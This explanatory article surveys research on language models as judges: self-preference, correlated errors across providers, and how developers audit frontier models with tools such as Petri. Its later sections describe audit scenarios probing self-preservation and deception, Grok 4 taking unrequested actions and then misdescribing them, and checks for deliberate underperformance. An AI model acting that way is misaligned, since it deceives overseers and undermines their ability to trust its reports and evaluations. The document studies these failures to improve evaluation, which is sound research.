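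Position bias also makes the study's most practical result harder to interpret. Compared with a panel of all four families, a panel in which one judge shares a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. The choice of judges therefore matters, but favouritism may not have caused every change. Using the Gemma judge alone changed 58.3% of outcomes, and much of that is probably due to its tendency to pick the first answer.

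### How the two studies fit together

Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, while Awuni and colleagues find family preference in all four model families they tested. The two studies measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues look only at cases where the judge's own answer should have lost, and count how many extra votes the judge gives it. Awuni and colleagues look at answers to open-ended prompts from models in the judge's family, including many pairs where either answer could reasonably win. Stylistic preferences have more room to affect judgements of open-ended answers than judgements of a maths problem with one right answer.

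The two studies' estimates are also closer than they seem, because the 90% is a relative reduction and the 6.7 is in percentage points. On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, the self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues' test averages about 7 points. The agreement may be a coincidence, and including the news summaries, whose substitutes are doubtful, would lower the average to about 1 point. But both studies are consistent with a remaining bias of a few points on open-ended work.

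A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two agents whose win rates are 3 points apart, but would rarely hide a 20-point difference.

### Newer and closed judges

The largest gap in both studies is the lack of current closed models. Awuni and colleagues tested none, and the only closed judges Roytburg and colleagues tested were the obsolete GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Other work from 2026 partly fills this gap, but its results vary with what the judges had to grade.

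The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same eight rank all the answers without knowing who wrote them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in a column comparison, the measure keeps the answer fixed:

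bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured themselves. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

This measure compares models only with one another, so it can't show which model's ranking is closer to a doctor's. It also has the same weakness as the column difference, because a judge that ranks at random will place its own weak answers too high. The average over the seven other judges always includes one from the same provider as the answer, so it doesn't show whether that judge would have been fairer than the model that wrote the answer.

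*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections. But models that favoured their own selections also tended to get high ratings from other judges, which suggests that their selections were better.

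The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the team controlled for quality and severity and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points in the same statistical model, but was no longer significant once the model allowed self-preference to vary between judges. The contrast with the medical study fits the idea that judges respond to familiar writing, although the tasks differ in other ways.

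Labels had a clearer effect. When Chae and colleagues told a judge that a selection was "your own", the judge scored it about 0.4 points higher than when they attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, naming the models slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 positions. The bank can avoid label effects by not telling the judge who produced what it is scoring.

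Favouritism also seems small on some narrower tasks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether agents had used software tools correctly, and a program supplied the right answers. GPT-5.4 overestimated its own accuracy as an agent by 1.2 percentage points, while its errors for four other models ranged from −2.4 to +3.4 points. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards models from their own families. But Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with fully objective criteria.

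These studies show that current judges can favour their own answers on open-ended text, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from uncertainty. Separating favouritism from uncertainty would require running the substitution test on current closed models, preferably with human experts deciding which answers are equally bad.

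## Whether models from different providers make different mistakes

A judge with no bias towards any model can still make the same mistakes as the agent, as the bank's judge did when it counted calendar days instead of working days. Using a judge from another provider fixes such mistakes only if models from different providers tend to make different mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, all now outdated. It counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This leaves out the questions that both got right, on which any two good models will agree.

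On HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 open models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Some pairs agreed closely despite having no public link that Kim and colleagues know of. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

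Some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the random baseline treats them all as equally likely to be chosen. Some of the extra agreement therefore probably comes from the questions and not from anything the models have in common. This makes little difference to a team choosing a judge, because a judge that picks the tempting wrong option will pass an agent that picked it too.

To find out which pairs agree most, the team ran a regression on each leaderboard. The table gives the results in percentage points. A standard deviation here measures the spread of accuracy across the models on that leaderboard, and the last row adds up three of the published coefficients:

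| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not tested | +7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +13.6 | +5.0 |

On HELM, which includes the closed commercial models, coming from the same company had little effect on how much two models agreed on their errors. Two accurate models from different companies agreed far more than two average models from one company. On Hugging Face, being related mattered more than accuracy, perhaps because many of the models there are modified versions of the same few base models. In a third dataset, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their errors relative to human scores were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.021 higher between models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from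 zero.

These figures don't measure whether related models tend to fail on the same questions. An alternative measure in the paper's appendix takes this into account by counting every question that at least one of the two models got wrong. Unrelated models gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of those questions. A shared company added 2.6 percentage points on HELM and 7.9 on Hugging Face, where a shared architecture added another 7.7.

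It is less clear why higher accuracy should raise agreement. Strong models may make most of their remaining errors on the questions with the most tempting wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly keyed question count as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger part of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's.

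### When the judge's answers become the answer key

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge answered the multiple-choice questions itself, and its answers replaced the official key. A program marked every other model by checking whether its choices matched the judge's. The judges never read anything the other models wrote, so a preference for familiar writing couldn't have affected the marks.

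Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, often most of all for models from its own company. It underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Suppose the bank's agent sorts 1,000 customer messages into four queues and gets 300 wrong. The judge sorts the same messages, gets 200 wrong, and passes the agent's answer whenever the two match. Both get 150 of the same messages wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, as the average pair of models did on HELM, the judge passes 90 wrong answers. If they do so on only a third, it passes 50.

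The judge's other 50 errors fall on messages that the agent sorted correctly, and it fails all 50. At 60% agreement, the bank therefore sees 700 − 50 + 90 = 740 passes, or 74% instead of the true 70%. At one third it sees exactly 70%, although 100 of the individual marks are wrong. In general:

reported pass rate − true pass rate = (share both get wrong) × (1 + agreement when both are wrong) − (judge's error rate)

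Suppose the bank replaces the agent with one that makes only 100 errors, 80 of them on messages the judge also gets wrong. At 60% agreement, the judge passes 48 of those errors and fails 120 right answers. The new agent therefore scores 82.8%, although its true accuracy is 90%, and its real improvement of 20 points appears to be only about 9 points.

A judge can even rank agents in reverse order of accuracy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for questions with two options and agents that are right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, one agent gets 850 and another gets 900. With only two options, an agent and the judge must agree when both are wrong, so the agent loses points only on questions it gets right and the judge gets wrong. The first agent loses points on 50 questions and scores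 95%, while the second loses points on 100 and scores 90%.

Real agents aren't strictly better than their judge, so the distortion is usually milder. The bank can also avoid much of it by giving the judge the correct queue or the rule for choosing it. None of the judges in this experiment had either. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and agent against ground truth, and the true negative rates discussed earlier support the same advice.

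### CAPA and similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that covers both halves of the problem: whether two models fail on the same questions, and whether they then give the same wrong answer. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), starts with the probability that each model assigns to each option:

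observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

It compares this with the agreement of two independent models that are equally accurate. Here P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option:

chance agreement = P₁ × P₂ + (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

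As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

The formula makes three corrections that simpler measures make only partly or not at all. It subtracts chance agreement, so two accurate models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas some older measures record only that both models failed. It also uses the models' probabilities, which matters near a tie, because a model that is 51% sure of an option and one that is 49% sure of it may choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost the same.

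If the bank's first agent and its judge each put probability 1 on their choice, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.58. Observed agreement is 0.74, so CAPA is 0.16 / 0.42 = 0.38. If the two agreed on only a third of their joint errors, CAPA would still be 0.29, because they are both wrong on 150 messages, where independent models would both be wrong on 60.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 difficult questions that make sense with or without answer options. They used the multiple-choice versions to measure the similarity between each of nine judges and 39 other models. On the open versions, each judge marked the models' free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer. All the judges date from 2024.

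Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve high scores. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

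This shows that leaving the judge out of a ranking, as some leaderboards do, is not enough to keep the ranking fair, because the resemblance that mattered extended beyond the judge's own family. It isn't clean evidence of shared mistakes, since the judges read the answers and could also have responded to their style.

### Stronger models and more similar errors

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average similarity (CAPA) to the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity than easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend.

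The models are old and the questions are all multiple-choice, so the trend might not hold for current judges. The best recent check suggests that it does. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 across ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes. That is better than Kohli's panel of nine, but the correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons, a seemingly significant difference between two systems was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for shared errors.

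So a bank that buys the two best models on the market from two different companies may find that their mistakes overlap more than it expects. An older or smaller model would probably make more distinctive mistakes, but it would also make more mistakes overall.

### A judge built differently

If all large language models make some of the same mistakes, a different kind of judge might not. One candidate is the decision model, a recent type of model that takes a question and a fixed list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast and fairly cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All the judges applied the same criteria to the same material, such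 as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, which people had already marked.

The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, and they cost far less. Jev cost about six cents over the whole test, and Gemini cost 325 times as much. But the language models usually repeated the decision models' most confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of material. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. For the Decider's errors, the figure was 218 of 252 (86.5%).

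A shared tendency to mark harshly would produce some of this overlap. The researchers therefore calculated how often each language model gave the same wrong mark on other items with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, independent errors would be repeated 50.3% of the time for Jev and 47.9% for the Decider. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, with repeat rates of 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

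Some of these may not be real errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items marked by several people, 62 were on items where those people disagreed among themselves, so the official label may be just one defensible reading. The judges also worked from rewritten criteria that may have left out conventions the human markers knew. For example, nearly all the judges gave learners' essays lower marks than people did.

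Shared training could also explain some of the overlap. The Decider is a modified Qwen model, and its training code uses a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label artificial examples. This kind of connection can also cause preference leakage. TypeSafe doesn't disclose what it trained Jev on.

The overlap limits what a team can gain from combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which the decision model judges the items it is confident about and sends the rest to a language model. The system can beat the language model alone only on items that the decision model gets right and the language model would get wrong, and there were few of those with Jev. Even with a confidence threshold chosen after the fact, the best combined system was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. On most of the material, though, a combined system could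 match the best language model for less than half the price.

### Choosing among outside judges

Models from other providers differ from one another as much as they differ from models from the judge's own provider. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a team already has a judge and wants a second model to check the judge's work. The second model, called an auditor, reads the first judge's reasoning and answer and then gives the final verdict.

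The first judge was Qwen2.5 72B, a 2024 model. It answered multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology, each with a sentence added to pull it towards a particular option. The sentence said that most people had chosen that option, that experts recommended it, or that the user believed it, or else mentioned an irrelevant fact about it. Nobody warned the auditors about these cues. Each figure in the table is the share of correct final answers on 200 questions, and the last column averages the four cues:

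| Auditor | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant fact | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |
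| Qwen2.5 72B checking Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 80.7% |

GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the cues, but it didn't help with the user's opinion, where GLM-5 was best. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest scores on the first three cues when it answered alone, at 87.5%, 82.0% and 97.0%, but was the worst auditor on average. As an auditor, it would have scored about 83% on the majority cue if it had copied Qwen's answers, so it must have overturned many correct ones.

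Wang and colleagues conclude that auditing within a family isn't enough, but the last row of their results supports this only weakly. That row is the only same-family pair they tested, and its first judge was much smaller than the others, so the comparison isn't fair. Even so, the pair had a higher average than four of the five cross-family pairs. On a separate test, in which judges chose between two replies after the user had stated a preference, all five cross-family pairs scored higher than the same-family pair (45% to 53%, compared with 40.5%).

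How much a model differed from the others also did not predict how well it audited. The team measured how differently nine models responded to five test prompts. Kimi was the most unusual, but it was the worst auditor. GPT-4o resembled Qwen about as closely as models from the same family resemble each other, so the best auditor was one that behaved much like the first judge.

Wang and colleagues got better results by trying the auditors out. They used half the questions to score each candidate, giving the most weight to how well it had corrected Qwen, and tested the choice on the other half. Picking the best auditor for each cue gave 88.4% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for no audit. When they left out the measured corrections and relied on difference and solo performance, the method chose Kimi every time and accuracy fell to 66.0%. This method requires knowing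 which cue is present, which the bank usually wouldn't.

### What a weaker judge can save

An outside judge can also be too weak to be worth much, even after a correction for its errors. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge can replace. They consider a team that has human marks for a random sample of answers and judge marks for as many answers as it likes. The standard method starts from the judge's pass rate and corrects it with the labelled sample:

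estimate = average judge mark on the unlabelled answers + average of (human mark − judge mark) on the labelled answers

The team can also blend this with the plain average of the human marks, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. With the best weighting, the blend is never less precise than the human marks alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method based only on these marks can do better, and that the saving has a ceiling:

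value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. If ρ² is 0.5, each human label counts for at most two, however many judge marks the team adds. The main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent is right, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. If the judge makes only half as many errors as the agent, each human label can count for up to four.

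The bank's earlier judge had a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.70. When the agent gets 77% of its answers right, ρ² is about 0.47, so 100 labels are worth up to 188. If the agent improves to 95% and the judge's two rates stay the same, the judge agrees with people more often (94% of the time, up from 89%), but ρ² drops to about 0.27 and 100 labels are worth at most 136. This is because there are fewer bad answers to find, so a larger share of the judge's failing marks are false alarms.

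In tests with models from 2024 and earlier, the value of a label was nearly always below two. It exceeded two when a leading model judged a much weaker one, and slightly exceeded two in one other case, when the judge reported its confidence instead of a simple right or wrong.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will rank agents correctly. A judge that agrees with people on 94% of answers could overstate one agent's score by 6 points and understate another's by 6, so without a correction, the ranking is only sure to be right if the true gap is more than 12 points.

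The limit applies when judging is about as hard as doing the task. If a bank asks the judge only whether a reply contains the date from the customer's record, judging is much easier, and a model weaker than the agent, or a small model trained specifically for this check, could reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Changing the provider doesn't raise the limit unless the new model is also better at judging.

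### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

The choice is hard only when the best unrelated judge is clearly weaker than a model from the agent's own family. Kim and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much an independent judge helps. In the sorting example, the agent and an unrelated judge were wrong on 350 messages between them and gave the same wrong answer on 90. A judge from the agent's company would pass about 9 more wrong answers than the unrelated judge at HELM's rate of 2.6 points, or 28 more at the Hugging Face rate of 7.9. If it also shared the agent's architecture, it would pass about 55 more.

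A weaker outsider might get 320 messages wrong, including 200 of the 300 that the agent gets wrong. If it agrees with the agent on 60% of those 200, it passes 120 wrong answers, while the relative passes 99 at the HELM rate and 118 at the other rate. The outsider also fails 120 right answers, and the relative fails only 50. On shared mistakes alone, the relative is therefore usually the better judge here. The outsider would catch more errors only if its own were much more independent of the agent's. With full independence, it would pass 32 wrong answers but fail 224 right ones, which someone would have to check.

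Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which companies used models to screen applicants. Using the latest model from each provider matched the best applicants to jobs more often than using randomly chosen models. The latest models made more similar errors, but their higher accuracy more than made up for this.

None of this accounts for favouritism, which appears when a judge reads text from a related model. A gap as wide as the one Pombal and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on code would cancel the related model's advantage in the sorting example. The stronger related model would probably be the safer choice for short instructions that the judge can check directly, where they found almost no gap.

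There is still little evidence on the newest judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges marked customer-service conversations by two agents, a Claude model and GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards the Claude agent's failures and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harder on GPT-4o. With only two agents, the study can't separate the effect of model family from that of ability.

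The paper also combined the four judges, whose biases partly cancelled out. They split two against two on 27% of conversations, so the results depended heavily on how ties were counted. When a pass needed three votes out of four, the measured gap between the agents was off by 2.7 points for airline customers and 0.5 for retail. When two votes were enough, the retail gap was 8.3 points too large.

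The bank can choose between the two judges by testing both on the same set of answers that people have already graded, including some that failed and some that passed. The failed answers should come from the agent the bank plans to use. If the related judge misses 30 of 100 failures and the unrelated judge misses 45, the unrelated judge's independence isn't helping. If they miss about the same number and raise about as many false alarms, the unrelated judge is the better choice, because it is less likely to become lenient when the agent's next version behaves more like the related judge's model family.

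## How developers divide the roles when they audit frontier models

AI companies face the same choice of judge when they audit a new model, but the agent is their own product. Before release, they test the model for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with crimes, and they publish the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies the model. The company usually writes the tests and often supplies the judge, and it has a commercial interest in good results. Using a judge from another provider only partly addresses this conflict of interest, because the company still decides what to test and what to publish.

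### The three roles in Petri

Petri, an open-source audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses separate models for three roles. An auditor stages a scenario, the target (the agent under test) responds, and a judge scores the transcript.

A researcher begins with a seed instruction, which describes the scenario in plain language. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a wealth-management firm asks an AI adviser, the target model, for portfolio recommendations. According to the adviser's files, it will receive new instructions the next day to favour high-risk investments, which bring in more fees. The researcher wants to know whether the target will try to protect its current goals. The auditor plays a partner at the firm, writes the client files and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If a conversation produces nothing useful, the auditor can return to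 an earlier point and try something else.

The judge then reads the transcript and quotes the important passages before it writes a summary and gives scores. Anthropic found that quoting first substantially reduced how many details the judge made up. The first version had 36 scoring dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A few exist mainly to improve the others. For example, despite the rubric's instructions, judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned because something else in it was notable. This seemed to happen less once they could score it as "disappointing" instead.

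A low score for bad behaviour can mean that the target behaved well, that the judge was lenient, or that the auditor never created a situation in which the target was likely to misbehave. The choice of auditor therefore matters too, even though the auditor assigns no scores.

### Five auditors and five judges

Anthropic's pilot tested 14 targets, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Kimi models, on 111 scenarios. To limit bias, it used five models from three providers as both auditors and judges: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini. Each auditor ran every scenario once on each target, producing 555 transcripts per target. All five judges scored every transcript, so each target received 2,775 sets of scores from 25 pairings of auditor and judge.

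GPT-5 scored three OpenAI targets (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) as less misaligned than the other judges did on the same transcripts. Its scores for the remaining targets were closer to those of the other judges. Anthropic calls this "slight evidence" of family bias. It plots the judges' average scores but gives no numerical estimate of the gap.

Besides favouritism, another possible explanation is that a judge and a target from the same company share a standard for misaligned behaviour that other judges don't apply. People disagree about what counts as misaligned, and a company trains its models to follow its own view of how they should behave. Human labellers would also have to choose a standard.

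One judge in five can't account for the largest differences in the pilot. On overall misaligned behaviour, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both averaged about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o averaged 0.42 to 0.44, according to Anthropic's announcement of the tool. A single judge can change a five-judge average by at most 0.2, and the gap is 0.27 or more. The order of the top two is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 slightly, and if GPT-5 was too lenient with itself, the true lead was larger. If the two Claude judges shared a small bias towards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the true lead was smaller, although Anthropic describes no such pattern.

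Judges can also distort an average without favouring any model. o4-mini tended to give either 1 or 10 and generally underrated concerning transcripts. If the other four judges give a transcript 3, the average is 2.6 when o4-mini gives it 1 and 4.4 when it gives it 10, so the judge with the coarsest scores has the most influence. The median would be 3 either way. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini as the only judge, but notes that it had tuned the judge's prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, which may have put o4-mini at a disadvantage.

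The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed fairly well with both the Claude and the OpenAI judges. In earlier experiments, when a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85, so even identical judges wouldn't agree perfectly. The pilot had no answer key, so the Claude judges' agreement doesn't show that they were right.

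Mixing providers was harder in the auditor's role. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one badly formed tool call in about 30%.

The averages depend on the scenarios as well as the target. If only 11 of the 111 scenarios give a target any reason to avoid being shut down, a target that avoids it in all 11 will still average about 0.1 on self-preservation. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing targets with one another and paying less attention to the absolute numbers.

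### One judge from each provider

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) used 181 scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors. It used a smaller but more balanced set of judges, made up of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. This gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per target.

Using three judges instead of five gives each one more influence on the average, but OpenAI and Anthropic no longer have two judges each to Google's one. Companies without a judge on the panel, such as Grok's maker xAI, could still be at a small disadvantage.

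Grok 4 had an unusually high score for deceiving users, and the researchers read the transcripts to find out why. Grok 4 would repeatedly take an action nobody had asked for and then misdescribe it when questioned. Readers can check this pattern against the transcripts, so it is better evidence than the average score alone. They can't tell from the average whether the score came from Grok 4's behaviour or from the makeup of the panel.

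Meridian Labs now develops Petri with a team at UK AISI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current manual, demonstrates it with GPT-5 mini as the target and two Claude models as auditor and judge, so the judge shares a provider with the auditor but not with the target. Users can choose a different model for each role.

### Claude as judge of Claude

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the company uses a larger private system with a similar design for its main audit, and Claude models have also been the judges in that system.

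In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes an audit of about 1,150 scenarios, which its researchers mostly wrote by hand. In earlier audits, the auditor had always been an older Claude model, to reduce the risk of a model grading its own output favourably. But Mythos Preview was far better than older models at drawing out concerning behaviour. Anthropic therefore ran every scenario twice, once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 as auditor and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, and averaged the scores.

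Anthropic reports no sign that the models favoured themselves. There was no measure on which Mythos Preview scored significantly worse than an older model in one set of audits and significantly better in the other. This check would catch a bias large enough to reverse a clear result, but it would miss one that only increased Mythos Preview's lead when it judged itself. The two sets also differed in both auditor and judge, so if Mythos Preview was especially good at exposing its own faults as auditor, that could have hidden some leniency as judge.

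Both judges were also Claude models, so this check couldn't detect leniency towards the whole Claude family.

The Mythos Preview card includes a comparison with judges from three providers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored 362 Petri transcripts for each model tested, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the auditors. The comparison covered six measures and used a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview, which ranked at or near the top on the safety measures. This comparison doesn't validate the main audit, which used different scenarios, many more measures and the final model.

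Anthropic also tested whether Claude judges favour Claude. A small model that was not one of the judges produced transcripts, some of which contained unacceptable actions such as misleading the user. Anthropic told the judges that either Claude or another frontier model had produced the transcripts, and the judges scored how safe the behaviour was. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

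This is good evidence that labelling a transcript "Claude" barely affects the stronger judges. It doesn't show whether they favour text that reads like Claude's, because the same small model wrote all the transcripts. Any preference for that model's style would raise the scores under both labels and disappear when the researchers compared them. Anthropic deliberately designed the test this way to keep the judges' ability to recognise their own work from affecting the result. In the main audit, however, the judge reads real Claude transcripts, with their usual style and reasoning.

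Another test in the card measured how well the models follow Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 1,000 transcripts for each model. Anthropic warns that a target might get higher marks because it reasons in the same way as its judge. The company doesn't think this effect is large and cites its earlier tests for self-preference, though those tests are more relevant to favouritism than to shared reasoning.

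In one part of the assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 1,000 transcripts for signs that a model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher then reviewed all 20 transcripts or excerpts that scored above a set threshold and found possible deliberate underperformance in one. Most of the others showed something else, such as a refusal that came after the model had already submitted its answer. The researcher didn't review the other 980 or so, so this check couldn't catch cases the judge had missed.

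The headline alignment scores for later Claude models still come from Anthropic's own audit. In July 2026, the company called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on that basis, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

### Rating Claude's share of research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses model grading to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

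February's low figure limits how much of the increase can come from the rating model over-crediting Claude at a constant rate. If the model wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of the work that people led, February's figure would have been at least about 5%, even if Claude had led nothing. The figure was under 1%, so the error rate in February must have been about 1% or less. The same rate in August would explain only about one of the 26 percentage points.

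This argument fails if the error rate rose. By August, more tasks may have involved both people and Claude, and it is harder to tell who led those. A change in the rating model or its instructions could also raise the figure. Researchers who did the work could label a sample from each month, and a judge from another provider could rate the same sample. An outside organisation would need access to Anthropic's internal records to repeat the exercise.

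Outsiders can test related claims without those records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the underlying model as well below the company's human researchers in AI research, and reports that results from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, were consistent with this view. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the company's pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. These tests can't confirm the 26% figure, but they give readers some evidence that doesn't come only from Claude's ratings of its own work.

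### Evaluators outside the company

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house evaluations on the other's publicly available models, and they published their findings in parallel. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Anthropic tested for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, as well as abilities that could undermine safety testing. The researchers used simulated settings and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards.

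Under this arrangement, the target's maker did not control the scenarios, the grading or the publication. A conflict of interest remained, because each company was testing a competitor. The models were already public, so the results could not affect their original release.

A change of judge model does much less. The table compares who controlled the different parts of an audit:

| Test | Target's provider | Who chose the scenarios | Who published the results |
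|---|---|---|---|
| Petri pilot, with judges from three providers | Anthropic and others | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Main audit of Mythos Preview, with Claude judges | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2025 exercise, Anthropic's tests | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2025 exercise, OpenAI's tests | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Andon Labs' test of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Andon Labs | Anthropic, in its system card |

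The choice of scenarios can affect the result even when the judge makes no mistakes. Some scenarios in the Mythos Preview audit continued real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic notes that other models could look safer on such a test even if they behave equally badly in other situations. It expects any such bias to be small and to benefit mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching to a GPT or Gemini judge would not remove the bias, because the judge would score the same transcripts.

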